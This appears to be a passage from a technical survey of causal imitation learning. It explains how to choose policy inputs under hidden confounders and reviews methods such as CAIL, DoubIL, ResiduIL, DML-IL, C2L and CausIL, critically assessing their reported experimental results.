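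The second possibility allows a later decision to make up for an earlier one. Suppose that the diagram is

first action → W → second action → reward

first action ← hidden variable → Z → reward

and the imitator must take its first action before it sees Z. It can't get that action right. If its second action depends on W, the mistake carries through to the reward. But if its second action ignores W and depends on Z, the first action stops mattering and the imitation is exact.

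The number of possible input sets grows exponentially, so the same paper gives a faster search, FindOx, whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the diagram. It works backwards from the end of the run, looking for variables that stop affecting the outcome once the imitator takes over the later actions. In this example, it first finds that W is a valid input for the second action, then that the first action could replace W, and finally that Z could replace the first action. With each replacement, one more variable stops affecting the outcome. If the search can't cover every action, no valid sets exist and the expert isn't imitable.

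The paper also tested cloning on 10,000 random models for each of four small diagrams. The two obvious rules of thumb, using every observed variable and using only those the expert used, each gave biased results in three of the four. The sequential criterion gave unbiased results in the three imitable diagrams and correctly rejected the fourth. But the average biases from the wrong inputs were all below 0.3%, so they did little harm in a typical random model, unlike in the coin example, which was built to be a bad case.

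### The same change in all four methods

Once an engineer has chosen the inputs, the learning algorithms stay the same. Writing z for the adjustment set, which may include past observations and actions:

- Behaviour cloning minimises −Σ log π(aₜ | zₜ).
- GAIL's discriminator becomes D(z, a), and its policy becomes π(a | z).
- SQIL keeps its rewards of 1 and 0 and trains Q(z, a) towards r + γV(z′).
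- IQ-Learn's implied reward becomes Q(z, a) − γV(z′).

Ruan and colleagues worked out the GAIL version and found that the input sets must also be minimal, meaning that removing any variable would break the criterion. Cloning only copies the expert's probabilities, but a method that optimises a reward has to evaluate policies that behave differently from the expert. Ruan and colleagues guarantee that this evaluation is correct if the input sets are minimal.

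In their two-decision example, a recorded variable Z₁ shares a hidden cause with the reward, and the expert ignores Z₁ when choosing the first action. Including Z₁ doesn't harm cloning, which learns to ignore it too. But the demonstrations can't be used to work out the reward of a policy that reacts to Z₁. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same point about non-minimal sets. Tagor and colleagues require only the ordinary sequential criterion for SQIL and IQ-Learn, although those methods also evaluate actions the expert didn't take.

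Ruan and colleagues tested cloning and GAIL on a synthetic task with two decisions and on another motorway task. In the motorway task, the speeds and accelerations came from real recordings, while the hidden variables, the misleading input and the reward were invented. These are the average rewards over 100 repetitions:

| Task | Plain cloning | Plain GAIL | Adjusted cloning | Adjusted GAIL | Expert |
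|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with a hint about the reward | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Motorway, with a hint about the reward | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Motorway, without a hint | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

In the motorway results, choosing the right inputs brought both behaviour cloning and GAIL up to the expert's level. Only adjusted GAIL also used the information that the reward rises with certain variables, and this raised its performance above the expert's. Plain GAIL did no better than plain cloning, as theory predicts for single decisions.

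An adjustment set can also include more variables than the plain methods use. In a simulated driving task with no fixed end, the plain methods used only the current state, while the adjusted ones also used the previous state and action. With adjustment, cloning's average reward rose from 0.44 to 0.67 and GAIL's from 0.46 to 0.87, compared with the expert's 0.80. But the reported error margins for the plain methods were several times larger than these gains, so the results are only weak evidence that the adjustment helped.

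### A sliding window for long runs

The exact sequential criterion becomes impractical over long runs because each action's adjustment set can include much of the history before it. By the end of a 1,000-step ant run, the set could contain about 35,000 numbers. Tagor and colleagues therefore apply the criterion to a short version of the task with k + 1 steps, then reuse the result at every step of the full task, keeping only the last k steps of history. They used a window of 10 steps for the ant and 2 for the humanoid.

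They prove that the resulting sets satisfy the full criterion if the short version's sets do and two assumptions hold:

- **Bounded influence.** Everything connected to a step through direct causes or chains of hidden common causes lies within the previous k steps.
- **The same structure at every step.** The rules by which variables influence one another don't change during the run.

The input window may need to be longer than the longest direct influence in the diagram. Tagor and colleagues give an example in which every influence lasts a single step, but hidden common causes link neighbouring steps into a chain. Conditioning on the variables inside a one-step window opens this chain, because they are colliders. The only variable that could block it lies just outside that window, so the window has to be at least two steps long.

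Computing the exact sets for a run of 2,000 steps took 14,854 seconds (just over four hours), while the windowed version took a few seconds. The sets are computed only once per task, so the time saved probably matters less than the smaller input's effect on training. On the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps. SQIL and IQ-Learn collapsed at 100 steps, but behaviour cloning did not. Tagor and colleagues blame the collapse on unstable bootstrapping with so many inputs.

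### Results in the mazes

The theory doesn't guarantee that the adjusted imitators will match the expert in these mazes. The ant robot's body direction affects both the expert's action and where the robot goes next, which creates a back-door path that the imitator can't block. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that this breaks the condition for exact imitation and treat their policies as approximations. Leaving out the compass removes the misleading association but doesn't replace the missing information, some of which the imitator can probably infer from its recent positions and velocities.

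These are the percentages of runs in which the adjusted versions reached the goal, under the same changed disturbances that left most of the plain versions at or near zero:

| Maze | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 77.9 | 74.1 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 39.8 | 7.3 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
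| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

On the ant mazes, the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of method. Every adjusted version beats every plain version, and on the large maze even adjusted GAIL scores 7.3%, while all four plain methods score zero. On the medium humanoid maze, the adjustment raises behaviour cloning only from 5.4% to 10.4%, but it raises SQIL from almost zero to 24.7%.

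According to Tagor and colleagues, SQIL and IQ-Learn achieve about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. This is right if you average the success rates before dividing. Calculating the ratio for each maze and then averaging gives 93% for SQIL but only 75% for IQ-Learn, about the same as cloning's 76%. The large humanoid maze, where very few runs succeeded, accounts for most of the difference.

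### Why the ranking changes

In the medium maze with the compass at half strength, GAIL did best, and plain cloning did better than plain SQIL and IQ-Learn. Without the compass, SQIL and IQ-Learn did best and GAIL did worst.

Bootstrapping could explain both results. It spreads what the Q-function has learned back to earlier steps, which would make a false association worse. When the inputs are sound, though, it lets an imitator that has drifted off the expert's route learn which actions lead back to it. Cloning can't learn this, and it falls further behind the expert as the routes get longer. On the medium humanoid maze, where successful expert runs averaged 976 steps, cloning reached 30.8% of the expert's success rate.

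Removing the compass doesn't fix GAIL's trouble reaching the later parts of a long maze, so GAIL's relative robustness among the plain methods is weak evidence of how well it will do with the right inputs.

The order of SQIL and IQ-Learn is much less certain. We can check it using the four strengths of compass disturbance, which work as repeats because the adjusted versions never receive the compass:

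| Maze | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium: average of four | 87.6 | 80.3 | 78.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| Ant, large: average of four | 55.9 | 40.5 | 14.7 | 50.1 | 52.5 |
| Ant, large: range | – | 39.8–41.5 | 7.3–25.9 | 45.0–54.6 | 46.8–58.9 |

IQ-Learn's lead on the large maze shrinks from 14 percentage points to about two. We'd expect this if the two methods were nearly identical, as the IQ-Learn pseudocode suggests. Both still beat cloning there at every strength.

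Changing the time limit had a larger effect. When Tagor and colleagues retrained the methods with 1,500 steps per run instead of 1,000, IQ-Learn's success rate on the large maze fell from 58.9% to 32.4% and behaviour cloning's fell from 39.8% to 25.3%. SQIL's rose slightly to 46.7%. Extra time shouldn't make a given policy less successful, so the drops must come from training. SQIL was the only method to score at least 45% on the large maze at both limits.

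### How an imitator can beat its expert

The π-backdoor criterion guarantees only that an imitator can match the expert, yet SQIL outperformed the expert on the medium ant maze and IQ-Learn did so on the large one. Tagor and colleagues suggest that these imitators cope slightly better with random disturbances because their training averages over many of them, but they didn't test this.

A simpler explanation is that each winning score was the highest of the four repeats. On average, both methods did slightly worse than the expert on both mazes. The results are good evidence that an imitator can come close to the expert without seeing its own direction, but weak evidence that it can do better.

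Clearer ways to beat an expert include using some knowledge of the reward, as adjusted GAIL did on the motorway, and luck, as with the clone that always takes the sheltered route at the junction.

### When the diagram is wrong

Choosing inputs this way requires a correct diagram, because a missing arrow can make a dangerous input look safe. Suppose an engineer at the junction knows that wind deflects the compass but doesn't realise that it also affects success on the exposed route. The engineer's diagram then lacks the arrow from wind to success, so the path through the compass doesn't reach the outcome and the compass passes the test. The resulting clone succeeds 51.7% of the time in the stronger wind, compared with 58.3% for the expert. The engineer can't detect the mistake from the demonstrations because they contain neither the wind nor the outcome.

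An unnecessary arrow can instead make the test rule out an imitable task. If the engineer wrongly believed that the direction the robot faces directly affected success, the test would find no safe inputs.

Ruan and colleagues argue that needing a diagram isn't a weakness specific to their approach, since ordinary imitation learning also assumes one, with no hidden confounders. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help an engineer who isn't sure which arrows to draw. They suggest learning the diagram from data, although such methods often only narrow it down to a group of diagrams that fit equally well. None of the maze experiments tested a wrong diagram.

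The window also requires hidden influences to be short-lived. Tagor and colleagues argue that the simulated mazes meet this requirement because outside forces there have only short-lived effects. A hidden goal that lasted a whole run would violate it, and so would slowly changing friction. For such cases, they suggest using the diagram to choose the variables and a network with memory to summarise their history, but they haven't tried this approach.

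### When confounding is weak

Dropping a sensor also discards any useful information it provided. The test doesn't account for this loss, because a diagram doesn't show how strong each influence is. With the compass disturbance at 15% of full strength, plain GAIL beat adjusted GAIL by about 4 percentage points on the medium ant maze.

Tagor and colleagues take this as a sign that a slightly confounded sensor can be worth keeping. But adjusted GAIL scored between 74.1% and 83.4% across the four repeats, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The other three methods did better without the compass even at 15%, although removing it gained SQIL only 6 points and IQ-Learn only 2. On the large maze, all four methods did better without it.

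### When the expert is poor

Tagor and colleagues also warn that SQIL and IQ-Learn degrade more than cloning when the expert is unreliable. Their evidence comes from the large humanoid maze, where the expert succeeded only 7.0% of the time, adjusted IQ-Learn 3.0% and adjusted cloning 8.0%.

Each imitator had only 100 test runs on that maze, so the comparison is between three successes and eight. The standard errors are 1.7 and 2.7 percentage points, or about 3.2 for the 5-point gap. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would have taken around 320 runs of each policy, and the other mazes had 1,000.

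SQIL matched cloning at 8.0%, so its result doesn't support the warning either. On the medium humanoid maze, where the expert was also unreliable at 33.8%, SQIL and IQ-Learn clearly beat cloning over 1,000 runs each. The warning is plausible in theory, since both methods treat the expert's behaviour as a sign of what is valuable, but these experiments don't establish it.

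## Methods for when no choice of inputs is enough

If a hidden variable, like the tail light on the motorway, affects both the expert's action and its consequences, there may be no safe set of inputs. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove how little can then be guaranteed from the demonstrations. In their setting, the next state and the reward depend on the current state, the action and a hidden variable drawn afresh at every step. Only the expert sees this variable.

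### What the recordings leave open

Suppose the expert takes action a in state s with probability P(a | s), and earns r̃(s, a) on average when it does, on a scale from 0 to 1. The recordings contain nothing about what a would have earned when the expert chose something else. It could have been 0 every time, or 1 every time. For an imitator that can't see the hidden variable, the true average reward of a therefore lies between

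r̃(s, a) P(a | s) and r̃(s, a) P(a | s) + 1 − P(a | s).

The same reasoning gives bounds on the probability of reaching each next state. Using such bounds when the data can't determine the exact value is called partial identification.

For a single decision, the lower bounds are enough to prove the main result. Summing over actions, the imitator's expected reward in state s is Σ r̃(s, a) P(a | s) π(a | s) in the worst case, while the expert's is Σ r̃(s, a) P(a | s). Since π(a | s) is never more than 1, the imitator does worse whatever its policy, as long as every action sometimes earns something. Ruan and colleagues extend this to longer tasks by working backwards from the last step. For any such recordings, there is an environment that could have produced them and in which every imitator earns less than the expert on average.

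The biased hidden coin is this worst case. The expert picks action 1 in 70% of cases and is always rewarded, so the guaranteed reward is 0.7 for action 1 and 0.3 for action 0. Those are also the true values for an imitator that can't see the coin.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that the learner will match the expert, but the learner may still do so. The same recordings could have come from an environment with no confounding, where a perfect clone would match the expert.

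Ruan and colleagues also generated 1,000 random problems in which the state, action and reward were each 0 or 1, and every imitator fell short of its expert. In the one problem they describe in full, the gap was −1.9019. Using their published probabilities and a discount of 0.9, the expert's expected total reward is 4.06 and the best total that an imitator can guarantee is 2.16. The difference is −1.90, so the reported gap is for the worst environment compatible with the data. If they measured the other 999 gaps in the same way, the theorem already implies that all of them are negative, and the experiment doesn't show how often imitators fail in ordinary confounded environments.

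### Two versions of GAIL for the worst case

A guarantee becomes possible if the hidden variable affects only the reward or only the next state. Ruan and colleagues adapted GAIL to each case.

**CAIL-R** is for a confounded reward. The recordings then show correctly where each action leads, but they guarantee only the fraction P(a | s) of an action's recorded reward. The algorithm therefore multiplies GAIL's reward by that fraction:

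−P(a | s) log D(s, a).

Discriminator training applies the same weights to the imitator's pairs. Actions that the expert rarely took become less attractive, because less is known about the reward they would bring at other times.

With the biased coin, solving the CAIL-R objective gives a policy that picks action 1 about 82% of the time and earns 0.63. That is better than ordinary GAIL's 0.58 but worse than the 0.70 from always picking action 1.

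The guarantee for CAIL-R holds only if the imitator's worst-case total reward is at least the expert's under every reward function the engineer considers possible. The condition fails if every action might earn the same positive reward, because the expert collects all of that reward and the imitator is guaranteed only part of it. The engineer must therefore know enough about the reward to rule this case out. The version built on GAIL allows any reward function, so the guarantee doesn't cover it in general.

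Another of Ruan and colleagues' examples shows how the guarantee can hold. The task has two states, and almost all the reward comes from one action in the first state, which the expert takes 62% of the time. An imitator given this information can always take that action and, in the second state, take the action more likely to lead back to the first. Calculated from the published probabilities, its guaranteed long-run average reward is 0.284 per step, compared with the expert's 0.264. CAIL-R did best in this example, while cloning and GAIL fell short of the expert. CAIL-R also beat both in a driving task where a hidden variable, such as a slippery road, affected the reward.

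**CAIL-T** is for cases where the next state is confounded. It trains the imitator in the worst environment that fits the recordings, which gives the best next states their lowest possible probability and the worst next state the remaining probability. Ruan and colleagues tested it on a treatment task based on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records that omits details such as the caregivers' experience. CAIL-T outperformed behaviour cloning and GAIL.

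Planning for the worst case can also lead to the wrong choice. In the example from the discussion of SQIL, the expert takes the risky and safe actions half the time each, and reaches the good state in 100% of risky runs and 60% of safe ones. For an imitator that can't see the coin, the bounds on the rate of reaching the good state are 50% to 100% with the risky action and 30% to 80% with the safe one. A cautious imitator would therefore choose the risky action, even though its true rate is 50%, against 60% for the safe action.

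CAIL-T is mainly useful when the imitator can't run in the real environment. If it can, it observes the true effects of its own actions and doesn't need bounds on them.

### Using older history to filter out shared noise

Tighter assumptions about the hidden variable can replace bounds with an exact answer. For shared noise, such as wind, the usual assumption is that the noise is added to the expert's intended action. An engineer can then use an instrument, a recorded variable that

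- is unrelated to the noise,
- helps to predict the current state, and
- affects the action only through the current state.

Here is a small example. A pilot tries to cancel any sideways displacement s by steering −s. The displacement comes from an older position z and a gust e, and the same gust also pushes the recorded action:

s = z + e

a = −s + e

Let z and e be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The four cases are equally common:

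| Older position z | Gust e | Displacement s | Recorded action a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

Cloning with squared error averages the actions at each displacement. The averages are −1 at s = 2, 0 at s = 0 and 1 at s = −2, which gives a slope of −0.5. The clone corrects only half of each displacement, because gusts that pushed the craft to one side also shifted the recorded action in that direction.

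The instrumental method groups the cases by z instead. When z is 1, the average displacement is 1 and the average action is −1. When z is −1, both signs flip. The line through these two averages has a slope of −1, which is what the pilot intended. The gusts average out within each group because they are unrelated to z.

The result holds for any z and e with zero mean and equal variance σ²:

cloning: E[sa] / E[s²] = −σ² / 2σ² = −0.5

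instrument: E[za] / E[zs] = −σ² / σ² = −1

More data wouldn't change the clone's slope. If the next displacement is s + a and the gust is still blowing, the pilot's policy leaves a displacement of e, while the clone leaves 0.5z + 1.5e, which has 2.5 times the variance.

### DoubIL and ResiduIL

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, applied this idea to sequences of actions. Each disturbance uₜ affects two consecutive actions:

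aₜ = π_E(sₜ) + uₜ + uₜ₋₁

The disturbance uₜ₋₁ also affected the previous action, which helped to produce the current state, so the state and the recorded action correlate through it. The previous state sₜ₋₁ came before that disturbance and can serve as the instrument. The right policy must satisfy

E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0,

which means that its errors average to zero for every value of the previous state.

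Swamy and colleagues give two ways to find such a policy. DoubIL uses a simulator to generate fresh current states from each recorded previous state, then fits the policy so that its average action over those states matches the average recorded action. The averaging is essential because pairing each fresh state with the recorded action would not remove the confounding. In the example above, when z is 1, the fresh displacements are 2 and 0 and the recorded action is −1. Pairing each displacement with that action recreates the original four cases and their slope of −0.5. DoubIL needs two independent samples of the current state to estimate the gradient of the averaged error without bias.

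ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains the policy against a second function f, which searches for previous states where the policy's errors don't average to zero:

min over π, max over f: E[2(aₜ − π(sₜ)) f(sₜ₋₁) − f(sₜ₋₁)²].

For a fixed policy, the best f is the average error given the previous state. In the example, a policy with slope β has an average error of −(1 + β)z, which is zero for every z only when β is −1. Like GAIL, the method trains two functions against each other, but f detects errors in predicting actions instead of comparing occupancy measures.

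Both methods performed better than behaviour cloning on simulated control tasks. They estimate what a deterministic expert intended in the states it visited, so they don't prevent compounding error, and their error bound grows with the square of the run's length.

Assuming additive noise lets instrumental methods avoid the usual conditions on the causal diagram. If noise could change the action in any way, the recordings would again give only bounds. Tagor and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which these methods don't need a full causal diagram but make stronger assumptions about distributions. The engineer still has to know some of the diagram's arrows, since a variable that directly influences the action isn't a valid instrument.

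### Noise that lasts longer, and a season the imitator can't see

In the airline simulation, ResiduIL was the method that filtered out the costs but ignored the season. DML-IL, developed by Shao and colleagues, handles both by letting the policy use the history hₜ. It assumes that disturbances at least k steps apart are independent, so the history up to step t − k can serve as the instrument:

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

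The algorithm trains one network to generate the next k steps from the older history, then trains the policy on that network's output. It uses only recordings.

An engineer has to supply k or an upper limit for it, since the recordings generally can't verify it. If k is too small, the instrument is still related to the noise. If it is too large, the instrument says little about the current state. Shao and colleagues measured the first problem by setting the true value to 10 and giving the algorithm smaller ones. On their scale, 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert without noise:

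| Value of k given to DML-IL | HalfCheetah | Airline tickets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

A small error in k did not hurt the score on HalfCheetah, but using half the true k halved it. On the airline task, the score fell more steadily as the error grew. When the true k was 20, DML-IL did little better than ResiduIL on the airline task even with k correctly specified, because history from 20 steps ago reveals little about the current season.

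Their error bound for a run of T steps is T²(cεν + 2δ), where ε is how far the learned policy is from satisfying the condition above, ν is large when the instrument is weak, c depends on the noise distribution, and δ measures how much about the expert-only variable cannot be inferred from the history.

However, the condition alone can't separate the right policy from the biased clone, because the clone satisfies it too. The clone's action is E[aₜ | hₜ], and averaging it over everything that happened since step t − k gives E[aₜ | hₜ₋ₖ], as the condition requires. In the pilot example, if the policy can use z as an input, the action −z fits all four cases perfectly, although the pilot was responding to s. ResiduIL avoids this problem because its policy takes only the current state as input.

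DML-IL's guarantee therefore needs a set of candidate policies that excludes the clone, because including it makes ν infinite and the bound uninformative. DML-IL did much better than cloning in all four of Shao and colleagues' environments, so the training procedure seems to avoid the biased solution in practice, but the experiments don't show why.

The choice of solver also matters. Shao and colleagues tried two other algorithms for the same condition, and neither learned good policies on the Ant robot. The robot tasks were also favourable because the recorded position was rescaled using the hidden target speed, which let the imitator infer the target from its history.

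### Searching for a valid instrument

ResiduIL relies on the previous state being a valid instrument, which it no longer is if a disturbance affects three consecutive actions instead of two. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that both ResiduIL and DoubIL became much less accurate in that case. The paper's method, C2L, is meant to infer from the recordings how far back to look for a valid instrument.

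C2L tests one past state at a time, starting with the most recent. For each candidate, it fits a policy whose errors average to zero given that past state, then checks whether the errors are fully independent of it. In the pilot example, the fitted policy is −s and the error is e, which is independent of z, so z passes. If a candidate is an invalid instrument, the errors can still average to zero at every value of the past state, but their spread or shape may change with it. C2L rejects the candidate if it detects such a change.

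The test can't work if all the relationships are linear and all the noise follows a normal distribution. In that case, errors that are uncorrelated with the past state are also independent of it, so every candidate passes. Zeng and colleagues prove that some non-normal noise is enough to make the test valid in linear systems, and they give a more technical condition for non-linear ones. They also assume that the noise affects actions in the same way throughout the task.

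C2L was tested on Lunar Lander and two simulated robots, with 10 to 50 expert trajectories and disturbances lasting 3 to 7 steps. With enough trajectories, it found a valid instrument more than 80% of the time under every noise distribution tested, and about 90% of the time on the two robots.

After choosing the instrument, C2L trains a policy either with a simulator, like DoubIL, or from recordings alone, like ResiduIL. Both versions outperformed cloning, ResiduIL and DoubIL when the data contained shared noise, but also when there was no confounding. Without confounding, cloning has no confounding bias to remove, so something else about C2L's training must have helped. That may also explain part of its advantage in the confounded tests.

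Another problem with the simulator version is that its published pseudocode omits the averaging that DoubIL requires. It pairs each fresh state with a single recorded action and minimises the squared error, which would bring back the slope of −0.5 in the pilot example.

### Inferring a fixed expert-only variable

When only the expert observes a variable, the imitator has to infer it rather than filter it out. If the variable stays fixed for a whole run, the imitator can infer it from the environment's responses alone, as the p_do policy does.

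Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, turned this into a practical algorithm:

1. Run the imitator's policy in the environment and record what happens.
2. Train a network on these runs to infer the hidden variable from the way states follow actions. (Variational inference is a method for approximating such probabilities.)
3. Use the network to estimate the hidden variable in each expert recording.
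4. Train a policy by behaviour cloning, with the state and the estimated variable as inputs.

At deployment, the same network updates its estimate during the run. The algorithm must train in the environment, but it needs no further help from the expert and avoids GAIL's unstable adversarial training. In Vuorio and colleagues' tests on confounded control tasks, it outperformed plain behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning.

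The hidden variable has to affect how the environment responds, so the imitator can't use practice to infer a target speed that affects only the reward. The network must also work on the expert's recordings, which may include states that the imitator rarely reaches while practising.

Their proof that demonstrations alone can be enough, if every recording covers every state and action infinitely often, uses a simpler method. For each recording i, count how often each state follows each action, and how often the expert chose each action. Then weight the recording by how well its environment explains the imitator's own experience so far:

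weight of i ∝ Π p̂ᵢ(s′ | s, a), multiplied over the imitator's steps.

The imitator follows the weighted average of the experts' policies. Suppose a lever fails a quarter of the time in one recording and three-quarters in another. If the imitator pulls it once and it fails, the second recording gets three times the weight of the first. How often the expert pulled the lever doesn't affect the weights, so the imitator doesn't latch.

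### Combining two imperfect clues

Sometimes the recordings include a noisy measurement of the expert-only variable. Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, give the example of a driver who brakes according to how slippery the road was a moment ago. The data contain the car's speed and an unreliable indicator of grip, such as wheel slip. Their method, CausIL, treats the previous state and the measurement as two proxies (imperfect clues) for the hidden variable.

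A small invented example shows how it works. The driver brakes only when the road is slippery, which is 40% of the time overall. The sensor is right 80% of the time, so it reads "slippery" 44% of the time. Now look only at moments when the car is at one particular speed:

| | Previous speed high | Previous speed low |
|---|---|---|
| Road is slippery (not recorded) | 75% | 25% |
| Sensor reads "slippery" | 65% | 35% |
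| Driver brakes | 75% | 25% |

CausIL looks for one score per sensor reading such that the average score equals the braking rate in both columns. The solution is 4/3 for "slippery" and −1/3 for "dry":

0.65 × 4/3 − 0.35 × 1/3 = 0.75

0.35 × 4/3 − 0.65 × 1/3 = 0.25

Applying these scores to the overall sensor readings gives 0.44 × 4/3 − 0.56 × 1/3 = 0.40. This is how often the driver would brake if the car were put at this speed at a random moment. It equals the overall frequency of slippery roads, although the calculation didn't use that frequency. Since 40% is less than half, CausIL's policy doesn't brake at this speed.

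The method needs each clue to have at least as many distinct values as the hidden variable, and the sensor readings must differ enough between columns for the equations to have a solution. The sensor's errors must be unrelated to the current and previous states once the hidden variable is known. The previous state may influence the action only through the current state and the hidden variable, and every state must be possible under every value of the hidden variable.

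The finished policy uses only the current state, so replacing or recalibrating the sensor doesn't affect it. It also still works if the relationship between the hidden variable and the state changes, as long as the variable's overall frequency stays about the same.

That robustness can reduce agreement with the driver while the link between speed and road surface holds. In the example, suppose that the previous speed was high at 80% of these moments. The road is then slippery 65% of the time, and a clone that sees only the current speed learns to brake, which matches the driver 65% of the time. CausIL matches the driver only 35% of the time. If the link disappeared at deployment, the clone would match the driver 40% of the time and CausIL 60%. CausIL therefore suits cases where the engineer expects the relationship to change.

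Bo and Ghassami compared CausIL with behaviour cloning, both with and without the measurement. They used simulated data and hourly records from intensive care patients. The patients' vital signs were real, but the treatment decisions came from a rule the researchers wrote, with blood lactate as the hidden variable. When the measurement errors changed between training and testing, the clone that used the measurement became much less accurate, while CausIL stayed stable. The tests measured agreement with the expert's actions, not patient outcomes or the policy's performance over a whole run.

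### Which of the four methods these repairs extend

Most of the repairs extend behaviour cloning:

| Repair | Extends | Hidden variable | Practice in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL-R | GAIL | Expert-only, affecting the reward | Yes, or a model learned from the recordings |
| CAIL-T | GAIL | Expert-only, affecting the next state | No, uses a worst-case model |
| DoubIL | Cloning | Shared noise, short-lived | Simulator |
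| ResiduIL | Cloning | Shared noise, short-lived | No |
| DML-IL | Cloning | Shared noise and expert-only | No |
| C2L | Cloning | Shared noise of unknown duration | Simulator or none |
| Vuorio and colleagues' method | Cloning | Expert-only, fixed for a run | Yes |
| CausIL | Cloning | Expert-only, with a noisy measurement | No |

None of these methods builds on SQIL or IQ-Learn, and instrumental-variable methods would be awkward to adapt to either. They estimate the action the expert intended, but SQIL and IQ-Learn also learn from the next state, which resulted from the action carried out, noise included. Replacing the recorded action with the intended one would pair the intended action with a next state that it didn't produce.

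Inferring the hidden variable looks more promising. If the expert's and the imitator's transitions both included a correct estimate of it, SQIL's Q-function could learn from both without the mixed-buffer error. An uncertain estimate would leave some of that error, especially early in a run.
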